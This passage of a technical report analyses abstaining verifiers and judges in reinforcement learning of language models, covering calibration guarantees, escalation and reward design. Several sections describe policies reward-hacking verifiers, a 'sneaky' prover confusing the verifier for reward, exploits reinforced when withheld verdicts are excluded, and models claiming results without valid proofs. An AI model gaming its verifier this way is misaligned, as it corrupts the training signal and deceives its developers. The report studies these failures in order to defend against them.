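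### How well verifiers fit the assumptions

Some of the assumptions suit a verifier well. The correct rule must be the same in training and in use, which suits a verifier because whether an argument is valid doesn't depend on who wrote it or when. The policy also produces its rollouts in batches, so a verifier can see a whole batch before judging any of it. This should help against reward hacking, because a policy that finds an exploit tends to repeat it. In the experiment where 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:", Rejectron would have withheld judgement on those outputs if its class included a rule that fitted the training data and rejected them. Developers can also add correctly labelled rollouts to the training set without losing the guarantee.

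However, the batches are small. With 1,024 labelled arguments, 1,024 rollouts and d = 10, the balanced limit on errors and abstentions is about 46% each. Adding labelled arguments alone would not fix this, because the lower bound depends on the number of labelled arguments or the number of rollouts, whichever is smaller. Pooling rollouts from many training steps would give a larger batch, but the policy changes between steps.

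That change causes a deeper problem, because the theory assumes that ordinary inputs come from one fixed distribution and attaches little or no penalty to abstaining on anything else. A developer would want every correct argument to count as ordinary, including those that use a method the policy has only just learned, because finding such methods is much of the point of training. For the policy's own rollouts, Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee raises the abstention limit by the distance between the training distribution and the rollout distribution, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the limit is 6% on the training distribution and the policy has moved a distance of 0.7, the verifier may abstain on 76% of rollouts without breaking the guarantee, and many of those could be correct.

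Another difficulty is that informal arguments are so varied that only a very rich class of rules is likely to contain the correct one. If the class is rich enough to fit any labels on the training data and the batch together, Rejectron will find a rule in the first round that contradicts h on every unfamiliar rollout, and will withhold judgement on all of them.

A smaller class, such as a linear head on 1,000 frozen features, may not contain the correct rule, which is unlikely to be exactly linear in those features. If the best rule in the class has an error rate of η, Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can guarantee to keep both errors and abstentions below √(η/8). For an η of 8%, that is 10%. The linear head also has a VC dimension of about 1,000, so limiting both errors and abstentions to 5% would take about 20 million labelled arguments and 20 million rollouts, whereas the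 preference datasets in *RewardUQ* had at most 273,000 comparisons.

The sequential results do not need a batch. But a policy in training reacts to the verifier's verdicts, so guarantees against adversaries who fix their inputs in advance do not apply. The p⁵ term for linear classifiers is 10¹⁵ when p is 1,000, far more than the number of rollouts in any training run. If the developer knew the distribution of ordinary arguments, the limit of d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes would hold even against a policy that reacts to verdicts.

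The guarantee would also require that the verifier be corrected after each mistake. Blanchard and colleagues show that the learner does not need correct labels for inputs on which it abstains, but it still needs them after wrong answers. A verifier that approves a wrong argument usually gets no correction, so it could approve the same exploit in every later batch. To obtain the guarantee, a person or an exact checker would have to review the verifier's verdicts as well as the cases on which it abstains.

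## Setting the threshold and passing on withheld cases

A verifier that can abstain needs a rule for when an argument is likely enough to be correct. Suppose that approving a wrong argument costs C, withholding a verdict costs k, and approving a correct argument costs nothing. If an argument has probability p of being correct, approving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, while withholding costs k whatever p is. Approving is worthwhile only when

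(1 − p)C ≤ k, or p ≥ 1 − k/C.

If a false approval is 20 times as bad as a withheld verdict, C = 20k and the threshold is 0.95. If it is 100 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99.

This rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, minimised either the expected cost of a machine's decisions or its error rate for a given rate of refusals. The usual modern version, set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), assigns the same cost to both kinds of wrong verdict. With C = 20k, a verifier would approve above 0.95, reject below 0.05 and withhold in between. Its decision depends only on which side of each threshold p is on. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

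The rule depends on p being accurate near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, if a verifier gives some type of argument a probability of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.7, each approval has an expected cost of 0.3 × 20k = 6k, six times the cost of withholding.

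### The curve of error against coverage

A developer who can't put numbers on C and k can instead choose the threshold from a curve that plots error rate against coverage. For a verifier that either approves an argument or withholds judgement, coverage is the share of arguments it approves. The developer lowers the threshold step by step, which raises coverage, and records at each step what share of the approved arguments are wrong.

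In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system withholds at each threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly below t adds approved arguments that are wrong with probability 1 − t, so summing these contributions gives the total error without labels, provided the probabilities are right. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.95 approves 5% of arguments, and 2.5% of those are wrong. A threshold of 0.8 approves 20%, and 10% of those are wrong. The average error is lower than 1 − t because 1 − t is the risk on the least certain approval.

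In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) measured such curves for language models that judge which of two responses people preferred. They showed each judge the two responses in both orders, averaged the resulting probabilities, and withheld judgement when the average was too close to 0.5. They used labelled comparisons to choose the most lenient limit at which the number of errors plus one was no more than the permitted share of accepted comparisons. The table gives coverage on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

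| Permitted error | 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge | 70-billion-parameter Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

When the two judges must rule on every comparison, their accuracy is similar, at 73.8% and 76.7%. At a permitted error of 10%, the larger judge can rule on more than twice as many comparisons as the smaller one, because its confidence better separates right verdicts from wrong ones. At a permitted error of 5%, both are almost useless.

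### How strict a filter could be in 2022

Some tasks allow much stricter thresholds. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* used a classifier to screen story continuations for injuries and blocked any with an injury score above about 0.002. If the scores were true probabilities, Chow's rule would give that threshold when letting an injury through is 500 times as bad as blocking a continuation.

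Researchers at Redwood Research chose the threshold by having people compare filtered with unfiltered continuations. They took the strictest setting at which they could still be confident that people preferred the filtered text at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. In a direct test, people preferred the filtered text 49.2–49.6% of the time, depending on the version of the classifier. Each version blocked about a quarter of harmless text and missed two or three of 2,447 injurious examples.

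Blocking so much harmless text did little damage because the generator could try up to 100 continuations per prompt. Retrying helps less on a problem whose only correct proofs look unusual, since the filter may block them all. The researchers left open whether such strict thresholds would work for open-ended tasks in general.

### A guarantee of agreement with human raters

An error rate measured on a few hundred labelled cases may be low by chance. To account for this, *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold so that a language-model judge agrees with the human majority on at least a fraction 1 − α of the comparisons it accepts. This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled cases.

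They calibrate the threshold on about 500 human-labelled comparisons, with δ = 0.1:

1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as a confidence of 0.999.
2. Count the comparisons the judge accepts, n, and its disagreements with people among them, e.
3. Find the highest true error rate R at which e or fewer disagreements in n would still have a probability of at least δ.
4. If R is no more than α, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop, and keep the last threshold that passed.

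For example, if 12 of 200 accepted comparisons are disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit R is just under 9%, so the threshold passes if α is 10%. With 16 disagreements, the observed rate is 8% but R is about 11%, so the threshold fails. The procedure tests thresholds in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, so it does not need a further correction for trying many of them.

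The guarantee holds even when the measure of confidence is poor, but coverage would then be low. Jung and colleagues found that judges' own probabilities were overconfident, so they built a measure called simulated annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five examples of one person's past preferences, then average the predictions and use the probability of the preferred answer as the confidence. For GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this reduced the expected calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. Examples with random labels reduced it to 0.113, so most of the improvement didn't come from imitating real people. Real preferences mattered more on summaries, where the error was 0.039 with them and 0.079 with random labels.

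To save money, Jung and colleagues arrange judges in a cascade. Mistral 7B judges each comparison first, GPT-3.5 gets those on which Mistral withholds judgement, and GPT-4 gets those on which GPT-3.5 also withholds. They calibrate each judge only on the cases that earlier judges left, and allow each a chance of at most δ/3 that its error rate exceeds α. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it can exceed α only if at least one judge's rate does, and the chance of that is at most δ.

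| Comparisons | Target agreement | Coverage | Random splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Reddit summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

With a target of 80% agreement with people on chatbot answers, the cascade judged 79.1% of comparisons, and the two cheaper models gave 88.1% of the verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people only 77.8% of the time. Simply choosing the threshold at which GPT-4's observed error met the target failed in about half of the splits.

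Jung and colleagues guarantee a judge's agreement with people, which is different from correctness. If most raters prefer a confident answer with a subtle error, a judge that shares their preference counts as right.

### More than two candidates

The method works less well for best-of-n selection, where the judge must choose among many responses. It relies on agreement rising with confidence, but with 20 candidates the judge spreads its probability over 20 options, so even an obvious winner may get a small share. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement than a more lenient one. For a 72-billion-parameter judge of summaries, this happened for 14% of pairs of thresholds with five candidates and 34% with 20. If confidence were unrelated to agreement, the figure would be about 50%.

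Li and colleagues first have the judge shortlist its top k candidates, with k large enough that the shortlist contains the human favourite with probability at least 1 − α. The judge then picks a winner only if that candidate leads the rest of the shortlist by a sufficient margin, and otherwise withholds judgement. They set the margin with the same kind of test as Jung and colleagues, so that at most a share ε of accepted choices are wrong when the favourite is on the shortlist. Overall agreement is then at least (1 − ε)(1 − α), or 81% if ε and α are both 10%.

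This last step also assumes that accepting only larger margins does not make the shortlist more likely to have missed the favourite. Li and colleagues found this to be approximately true in their data. With ten candidates and a target of 81%, their strongest judge covered 64–72% of cases across four datasets and met the target in 95–97% of random splits. Using the same confidence measure in a single step, it covered 50–58% of cases and met the target in 72–79% of splits. A cascade of three judges covered 81% of cases on summaries.

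### How many labelled cases a guarantee takes

Certifying a strict limit on the error rate takes many labelled cases. Even with no errors, a single test at δ = 0.1 needs 22 accepted cases to establish an error rate below 10%. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) studied verifiers of mathematical reasoning with only 67–158 labelled problems for calibration. Allowing for a choice among 20 thresholds, the minimum is 51 accepted cases without an error for a 10% limit and 104 for a 5% limit. The same formula gives 528 for a 1% limit. At the 5% limit, every verifier tested in the paper had coverage below 0.1%.

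A procedure that finds no acceptable threshold withholds every verdict, and this counts as a success because it approves nothing wrong. A procedure can therefore meet a 90% guarantee even if it finds a threshold only 10% of the time and is wrong whenever it does. In Balaji's simulations, the standard procedure failed in at most 0.3% of calibration samples overall, but in one setting it failed in 69% of the few samples for which it returned a threshold. Most of these failures were small, with the true error typically 4–12% above the limit in relative terms. A developer should still check how often a procedure returns a threshold.

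### When the policy changes the source of cases

All these guarantees assume that calibration and test cases come from the same source, so any given kind of mistake is equally likely in both. The error rate on the calibration set is then evidence about the error rate on new cases. If the policy starts writing a kind of argument that was absent from the calibration set, the calibration labels provide no evidence about how well the verifier judges it, however many labels there are.

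Suppose that 1% of approvals were wrong at calibration. Later, a fifth of approvals are arguments of a new kind, and 60% of those are wrong. The error rate among approvals is now

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%.

Milder changes may do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from another. The cascade still met its targets in over 90% of splits, with somewhat lower coverage. But none of those chatbots had trained against the judge, and Badshah and colleagues say that strategic behaviour by the judged models could weaken their own guarantee.

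Balaji tested larger changes. When he moved verifiers to a different benchmark, the error exceeded the limit in 40 of 45 cases where the new task was harder and in none of 27 where it was easier. He also used the verifier to choose the best of 32 solutions. In three of the four combinations of model and verifier for which the procedure returned a threshold, the error among accepted solutions exceeded the limit by 12–52%. The overall failure rate stayed within the guarantee only because the procedure so often returned no threshold.

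One remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tests this on predictions of robot movements, using ranges designed to contain the true result 90% of the time. Without reweighting, that figure fell to 81.6%, 69.0% and then 55.0% as the data shifted. Reweighting brought it back above 90%. However, the weights depend on how much more common each case has become, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes as hard to estimate for high-dimensional data. Reweighting also can't help with a kind of argument that has no calibration cases.

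Another remedy is to recalibrate as the policy changes. *C-GRPO* (2026) does this at each training checkpoint and bounds the loss between recalibrations by the distance between the old and new distributions. In the example above, a fifth of approvals are new, so such a bound would allow the error rate to rise from 1% to about 21%. New labels also go out of date, because each policy update depends on earlier verdicts and affects which cases the verifier receives next. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this feedback covariate shift and notes that standard guarantees do not directly cover it. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, methods that recalibrate continuously offer guarantees only in the long run, not after any fixed number of cases.

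### Sending withheld cases to a stronger judge

A developer can drop the withheld cases, give them a fixed reward, or pass them to a judge that is too slow or expensive to use on every case. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) takes the last approach during reinforcement learning. Its 8-billion-parameter reward model compares two responses and estimates its own epistemic uncertainty, much as a Bayesian linear head does. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, judges which response is better or whether they tie. The policy generates four responses to each prompt, and each response's training signal is its average lead over the other three.

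The limit applies only to uncertainty from missing data. Xu and colleagues reason that a stronger judge would add little where people disagree. People do disagree on some withheld cases. In Jung and colleagues' study, an average of 81.5% of raters sided with the majority on withheld comparisons, compared with 90.2% on accepted ones.

The table shows results on RM-Bench, a set of 11,943 comparisons designed to separate content from style.

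| Comparisons sent to R1 | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 518 s |
| The most uncertain 10.7% | 71.6% | 1,113 s |
| The most uncertain 44.1% | 81.9% | 3,007 s |
| A random 44.1% | 77.1% | 2,615 s |
| All | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

Uncertainty was a useful guide to where help was needed, though the uncertain comparisons also took R1 longer.

The effect on the trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where another language model judges the answers, the policy's win rate was 28.1% without R1 and 29.8% when R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons. Sending R1 a similar number of comparisons chosen at random gave 28.5%. Sending it 6–9% at random gave 26.5–27.7%, which is worse than not using R1, so differences of one or two points may be mostly noise.

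### When the stronger judge has the same blind spot

Escalation can turn a harmless withheld verdict into a false approval. Suppose a verifier withholds on 90% of the arguments that use some exploit and approves the other 10%. If the stronger judge wrongly approves 80% of the withheld arguments, the exploit succeeds in 82% of attempts (10% plus 72%). Dropping the withheld cases would have kept its success rate at 10%. Xu and colleagues assume that R1 is reliable and treat its preferences as nearly certain, so R1's mistakes enter training at full weight.

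A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it makes the same mistakes as the verifier. On the chat section of another benchmark, RewardBench, R1 was no more accurate than the small reward model (95.5% against 95.8%). Yet when R1 judged the most uncertain 42.5% of comparisons across the whole benchmark, accuracy on the chat section rose to 98.3%. This could only happen because the two models made different mistakes. The overlap in mistakes can also be large, as it was in Afrin and Shihab's panel of judges.

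A developer can test the stronger judge on withheld cases by having people or an exact checker label a sample of them. Jung and colleagues' cascade does this by calibrating each judge on the cases that earlier judges withheld, and even the last judge can withhold. This calibration can reveal only blind spots that appear in the calibration data.

### Labelling withheld cases and retraining

Labels on withheld cases can also become training data. Xu and colleagues suggest retraining the reward model on comparisons that R1 has judged, or sending the most uncertain ones to people. Correct labels teach the verifier to judge arguments it previously withheld judgement on, and bring its training data closer to what the policy now writes. But if the judge that supplied the labels has a blind spot, the verifier learns it too, and may then confidently approve arguments that exploit it instead of withholding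 judgement.

Uncertain cases may not be the best ones to label. Gleave and Irving found that choosing them worked no better than choosing at random. Labellers may also be unable to decide on these cases. The Redwood team counted text marked "Unsure" as injurious during training to keep its classifier cautious.

That team also retrained its classifier on examples that had fooled it. People using a tool that suggested word changes then needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure, up from 13. But examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier versions nearly as often, so most of the remaining failures were old ones that three rounds of retraining had not removed.

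Retraining changes the verifier's scores, so the guarantee for the old threshold no longer holds. The newly labelled cases can't be used to set a new threshold because the verifier withheld judgement on all of them, so they provide no information about errors among its approvals. Finding an exploit that the verifier confidently approves requires checking a random sample of recent approvals, which can be small if the exploit is common. At the 12.8% error rate in the earlier example, 50 approvals would contain about six errors on average, compared with 0.5 at the original 1% rate.

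## What the policy learns from a withheld verdict

If neither a person nor a stronger judge evaluates a withheld case, the training algorithm must either assign it a reward or leave it out of training. That choice determines whether the policy learns to avoid withheld verdicts, ignore them or seek them.

The effect is easy to calculate for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard algorithm for training language models on a verifier's rewards. The policy writes a group of rollouts for each prompt, often eight, and the algorithm gives rollout i the advantage

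A_i = (r_i − r̄)/s.

Here r_i is the rollout's reward, r̄ is the group's mean reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes a rollout more likely. This is also true in Dr. GRPO, the variant SignCert-PO is based on, although Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by s.

### Zero, nothing or a half

Suppose a verifier approves two of eight rollouts, rejects four and withholds its verdict on two. An approval scores 1 and a rejection 0. The table shows the advantages under three ways of handling the rollouts without a verdict.

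| Treatment of withheld rollouts | Approved | Rejected | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Exclude them | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Score them 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 |

If a withheld verdict scores 0, the group has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so a withheld rollout gets a normalized score of (0 − 0.25)/0.43 = −0.58, the same as a rejected one.

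Exclusion usually means replacing a rollout's missing reward with the mean of the judged rollouts, which gives that rollout zero advantage and keeps the group at full size. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), which trains robot-control policies in simulation, does this when its judge gives different rewards to a rollout and its replay. If more than two of the eight rollouts in a group have inconsistent rewards, it discards the whole group.

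A withheld rollout gets a positive advantage whenever its score exceeds the mean reward of the judged rollouts. That mean is one-third in this example, so the policy learns to seek abstention when withheld rollouts score 0.5, even though 0.5 is halfway between approval and rejection. If the verifier had approved five of the six judged rollouts, the same score would have given the withheld rollouts an advantage of −0.71.

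The incentive is strongest on problems the policy can't solve. If the verifier rejects six rollouts and withholds its verdict on two, a score of 0.5 gives those two an advantage of +1.73 each, the same as an approved rollout gets in the first row of the table. A score of 0.01 would give them the same advantage, because dividing by s cancels the size of the score. Even a small reward for withheld verdicts can therefore have a large effect on hard problems.

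If the verifier withholds its verdict on all eight rollouts, they all get the same reward, whatever it is, and every advantage is zero. Even a heavy penalty would teach the policy nothing, and only the KL penalty, if there is one, would still act on it. Excluding withheld rollouts can remove the signal even when the verifier approves some of the others. If it approves two and withholds its verdict on six, exclusion leaves two equal rewards and no signal, whereas scoring the six at 0 would still reinforce the two approved rollouts.

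### When abstention pays better than an attempt

Suppose the policy can either make an ordinary attempt, which the verifier approves with probability p and otherwise rejects, or write something on which the verifier always withholds its verdict. The reward is 1 for an approval, 0 for a rejection and w for a withheld verdict. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) analyses this kind of choice between a certain reward and an uncertain one.

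If k of the n rollouts in a group take the sure payoff, the group's expected mean reward is (kw + (n − k)p)/n. Subtracting this from each option's expected reward gives the expected advantages, before any division by s:

- withheld: ((n − k)/n) · (w − p)
- attempted: (k/n) · (p − w).

In any group that contains both kinds of rollout, training favours abstention when w is greater than p. With w = 0.5, it favours abstention on a problem where the verifier approves 20% of attempts, but not on one where it approves 90%. This affects hard problems first, and these are often the ones where the policy has most to learn.

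The probability p is the chance that the verifier approves an argument, not that the argument is correct. A verifier that rejects many correct arguments therefore makes abstention more attractive, even on problems the policy usually solves.

Ordinary attempts can also end in a withheld verdict. If the verifier approves a share a of them and withholds its verdict on a share h, an attempt is worth a + hw on average. Seeking abstention then pays when

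w > a/(1 − h),

which is the share of judged attempts that the verifier approves. In the invented counts from the start of this report, the verifier approved 454 of 720 judged arguments, so the break-even payoff is 0.63 on average, though it would be lower on harder problems.

Scoring withheld verdicts 0 still leaves the policy an incentive to seek them if rejections score below 0. If a rejection scores −λ, an attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of p − λ(1 − p), so the policy does better to seek abstention when p is below λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's threshold again, but now applied by the policy. With λ = 1, the threshold is 0.5, the same as when rejections score 0 and withheld verdicts score 0.5.

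The policy still has to sample outputs on which the verifier abstains before GRPO can reinforce them. Unusual notation or formatting might be enough to trigger a novelty detector.

### What a misleading prover gains

If withheld verdicts are rewarded, a prover like Kirchner and colleagues' "sneaky" prover can earn reward by keeping the verifier unsure, without convincing it of anything. Any false approval earns the prover extra reward.

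Exclusion has a less obvious weakness. Suppose that a group contains four honest attempts, of which the verifier approves two and rejects two. The other four rollouts use an exploit, and the verifier approves one of them and withholds its verdict on three. The average advantages are:

| Treatment of withheld rollouts | Honest attempts | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| Exclude them | −0.20 | +0.20 |
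| Score them 0.5 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

Exclusion reinforces the exploit because it discards the exploit's three failures and keeps its one success. In effect, it compares approval rates only among judged rollouts, 100% for the exploit and 50% for the honest attempts. Giving withheld rollouts an advantage of zero is therefore not neutral towards a strategy that often produces them.

Excluding withheld verdicts from training would be safe if the verifier never approved a wrong argument, because the exploit would then have no successes to reinforce. If the verifier sometimes approves wrong arguments, scoring withheld verdicts at 0 is more cautious, but it also discourages correct arguments that are unfamiliar. In the invented counts, 120 of the 280 arguments with a withheld verdict were correct.

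### Models paid to say "I don't know"

In the closest experiments on this incentive, the policy rather than the verifier can abstain. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, so the formula predicts that it should prefer "I don't know" once λ exceeds 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3.

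| Penalty for a wrong answer | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | "I don't know" after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The model began abstaining on harder problems first. At a penalty of 2.93, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times in eight before training, but on only 1% of the others. At the harshest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight samples before training.

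The model's starting accuracy was low enough that it should have stopped answering at 2.93 too. It kept answering because training raised its accuracy above 75% within 40 steps. At 9.38, its accuracy had reached only 77–80% by the time it stopped answering.

A model can say "I don't know" at any time, but a policy has to learn what makes a verifier abstain, so the same incentive might take longer to affect the policy. Saying "I don't know" is also honest, unlike writing an argument to confuse a verifier.

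Another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments is closer to the misleading prover. Two models judged whether Python functions were correct. If a model called a function buggy, it had to give an input on which the function failed, which a program could check. If it called the function correct, it received 0.3 points without any check. When reporting a bug was worth on average at most 95% of the guaranteed 0.3 points, both models came to report bugs in no more than 3% of buggy functions. When it was worth twice as much, they reported bugs in 74% and 66% of them.

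The order of training also mattered. In a logic task, a model had to decide whether a statement followed from given rules, and it could earn a guaranteed reward by claiming, without a valid proof, that the statement followed. Models that had this option from the start soon gave the honest answer on only 4–15% of statements that did not follow, though they later partly recovered. Models that were first rewarded only for valid proofs, and got the option later, stayed at or above 67% in all three runs. This suggests that a developer who wants to reward withheld verdicts should wait until the policy is good at ordinary attempts.

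### How abstention spreads to easy problems

The comparison of w with p treats each problem separately, but one network handles them all. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can learn from hard questions to stop answering easy ones.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with a penalty large enough that answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer these questions, it was still right 94–97% of the time. The probability stayed at 1.000 when they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so those questions had caused the drop.

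The KL penalty did not prevent this, because its gradient towards the starting model shrinks as the probability of answering approaches zero. The reward's gradient shrinks by the same factor. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after about 6,000 steps of answering almost nothing. If a policy learns to write in a way that makes the verifier abstain on hard problems, that habit might similarly spread to easy ones, though nobody seems to have tested this.

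GRPO's division by s also changes the effective size of the penalty. If one rollout in a group of eight gives an answer and the other seven abstain, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. The policy then learns to answer when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, although the scoring rule sets the threshold at 90%. Bottman and Oblomkov left out the division by s in their runs, so this did not affect them.

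Some training systems discard groups in which every reward is the same and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this does not fix the collapse, because each rollout's average effect on the policy stays the same. They instead make the model always answer and state its confidence, and apply a threshold only after training. This is hard to apply to an abstaining verifier, whose purpose is to avoid rewarding outputs it can't judge.

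### When a proof check is inconclusive

In mathematics, failing to find a proof leaves a claim open, which amounts to a withheld verdict. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, train models without an answer key by using Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks proofs. Their method works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight solutions to a problem.
2. The most common final answer becomes the candidate.
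3. Language models translate the problem and the candidate into a formal statement, check that the translation is faithful, and make up to 16 attempts to prove it.
4. If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with the candidate answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.
5. If not, the result is inconclusive and a fallback called ResZero sets the rewards.

An inconclusive result may mean that the candidate is wrong, or only that the translation or the search for a proof failed. ResZero gives the candidate's supporters a small penalty and ranks the other solutions by how many of them agree. Let α be the candidate's share of the eight solutions. For each other solution i, let z_i be the share of the remaining non-candidate solutions that give the same answer as i, and let z̄ be the average of these shares. The rewards are

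- −cα(1 − α) for solutions with the candidate answer
- α(z_i − z̄) + cα² for the others.

The constant c sets the size of the penalty and was 0.01 in the main experiments. The rewards in a group always add up to zero.

For example, suppose four solutions give the candidate answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third. Then α is 0.5, z_i is 2/3 for each of the three solutions and 0 for the single one, and z̄ is 0.5. After GRPO's normalisation, the advantages are −0.02 for solutions giving the candidate answer, +0.84 for those giving the second answer and −2.42 for the one giving the third. The fallback hardly affects the candidate here and mostly promotes the second answer.

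When seven solutions agree and one differs, however, the terms in z vanish, and dividing by s magnifies the small terms in c that remain. The differing solution gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven get −0.38 each. If the seven were right and Lean merely failed to find a proof, training strongly reinforces a wrong answer.

The published figures allow an estimate of how often ResZero penalises a correct candidate. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the Lean system approved were correct (its precision), and it approved 88.0% of correct answers (its recall). A language-model judge had lower precision (75.9%) but higher recall (96.1%). The Lean system's false approvals come mainly from translation errors, since Lean's proof check is sound.

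During one training run, the share of groups with an inconclusive result fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, while the share of groups whose most common answer was correct rose from 50.9% to 67.9%. If recall stayed at 88.0%, about 13% of unproved candidates were correct at the start and 28% at the end, so a growing share of ResZero's penalties would have fallen on correct answers as the policy improved.

When the most common answer was wrong, the second most common was seldom correct either, because 78–85% of these groups contained no correct solution. ResZero's benefit may therefore come less from finding the right answer than from keeping the policy's answers varied, an effect Chen and colleagues observed.

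They compared ResZero with other fallbacks on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general ability. The table gives the average scores.

| Reward when the proof check is inconclusive | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 | 37.1 |
| Zero for every solution | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 | 35.8 |
| Reward a randomly chosen answer | 30.1 | 27.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
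| Reward the most common answer | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 | 31.0 |
| Majority voting without a proof check | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 | 35.0 |

On average, ResZero scored 1.3 points higher than a reward of zero and 6.1 points higher than a reward for the unproved majority answer. Giving every solution zero provides no learning signal, just as when the verifier withholds judgement on a whole group, so most of the 6.1-point gain came from not rewarding unproved answers.

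The last two rows should have the same scores, because rewarding the most common answer whether or not Lean accepts a proof is plain majority voting. Yet they differ by 4.0 points on average and by 7.2 for the largest model, so either chance or some difference in the set-up had a large effect. ResZero's lead of 1.3 points is therefore weak evidence that it improves on giving no signal.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of attempts at a proof. Recall was about 30% with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16, while precision stayed near 85%. The policy's final accuracy was similar in each case, so withholding many more verdicts did little harm, at least in this experiment.

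### Leaving out rollouts on which judges disagree

*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tests exclusion on open-ended questions. In its method, called RaRE, two language models rate each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. If the ratings differ by more than a set fraction of the scale, the response gets the mean reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is zero.

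They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average with exclusion | 0.347 |
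| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, with exclusion | 0.364 |

With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, excluding the roughly 5% of rollouts with the greatest disagreement raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. The best configuration also gave a judge less weight when that judge spread its probability over several ratings.

Exclusion did not help at every threshold. On a subset of 1,000 questions, the score for Gemini and DeepSeek was 0.314 with no exclusion, 0.273 with 2% of rollouts left out, 0.330 with 5%, 0.301 with 9% and 0.251 with 14%. The decline above 5% may have occurred because too little signal remained, but it is hard to see why leaving out 2% would lower the score when leaving out 5% raised it. Differences between training runs may explain much of this pattern. The error margins for HealthBench reflect the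 choice of test questions, not variation between runs.

On science questions, where Liu and colleagues did repeat the training five times, the best RaRE version scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not significant. In another test on medical questions, GPT-4o mini alone supplied the reward and the second judge only identified disagreements. Excluding those disagreements raised the score from 0.339 to 0.342, so exclusion by itself added little there.

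In four additional runs with GPT-4o mini and a newer DeepSeek model, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.61% of the excluded rollouts, so they were far from a random sample. In one case, the rubric required the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified, but GPT-4o mini still rated it 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96.

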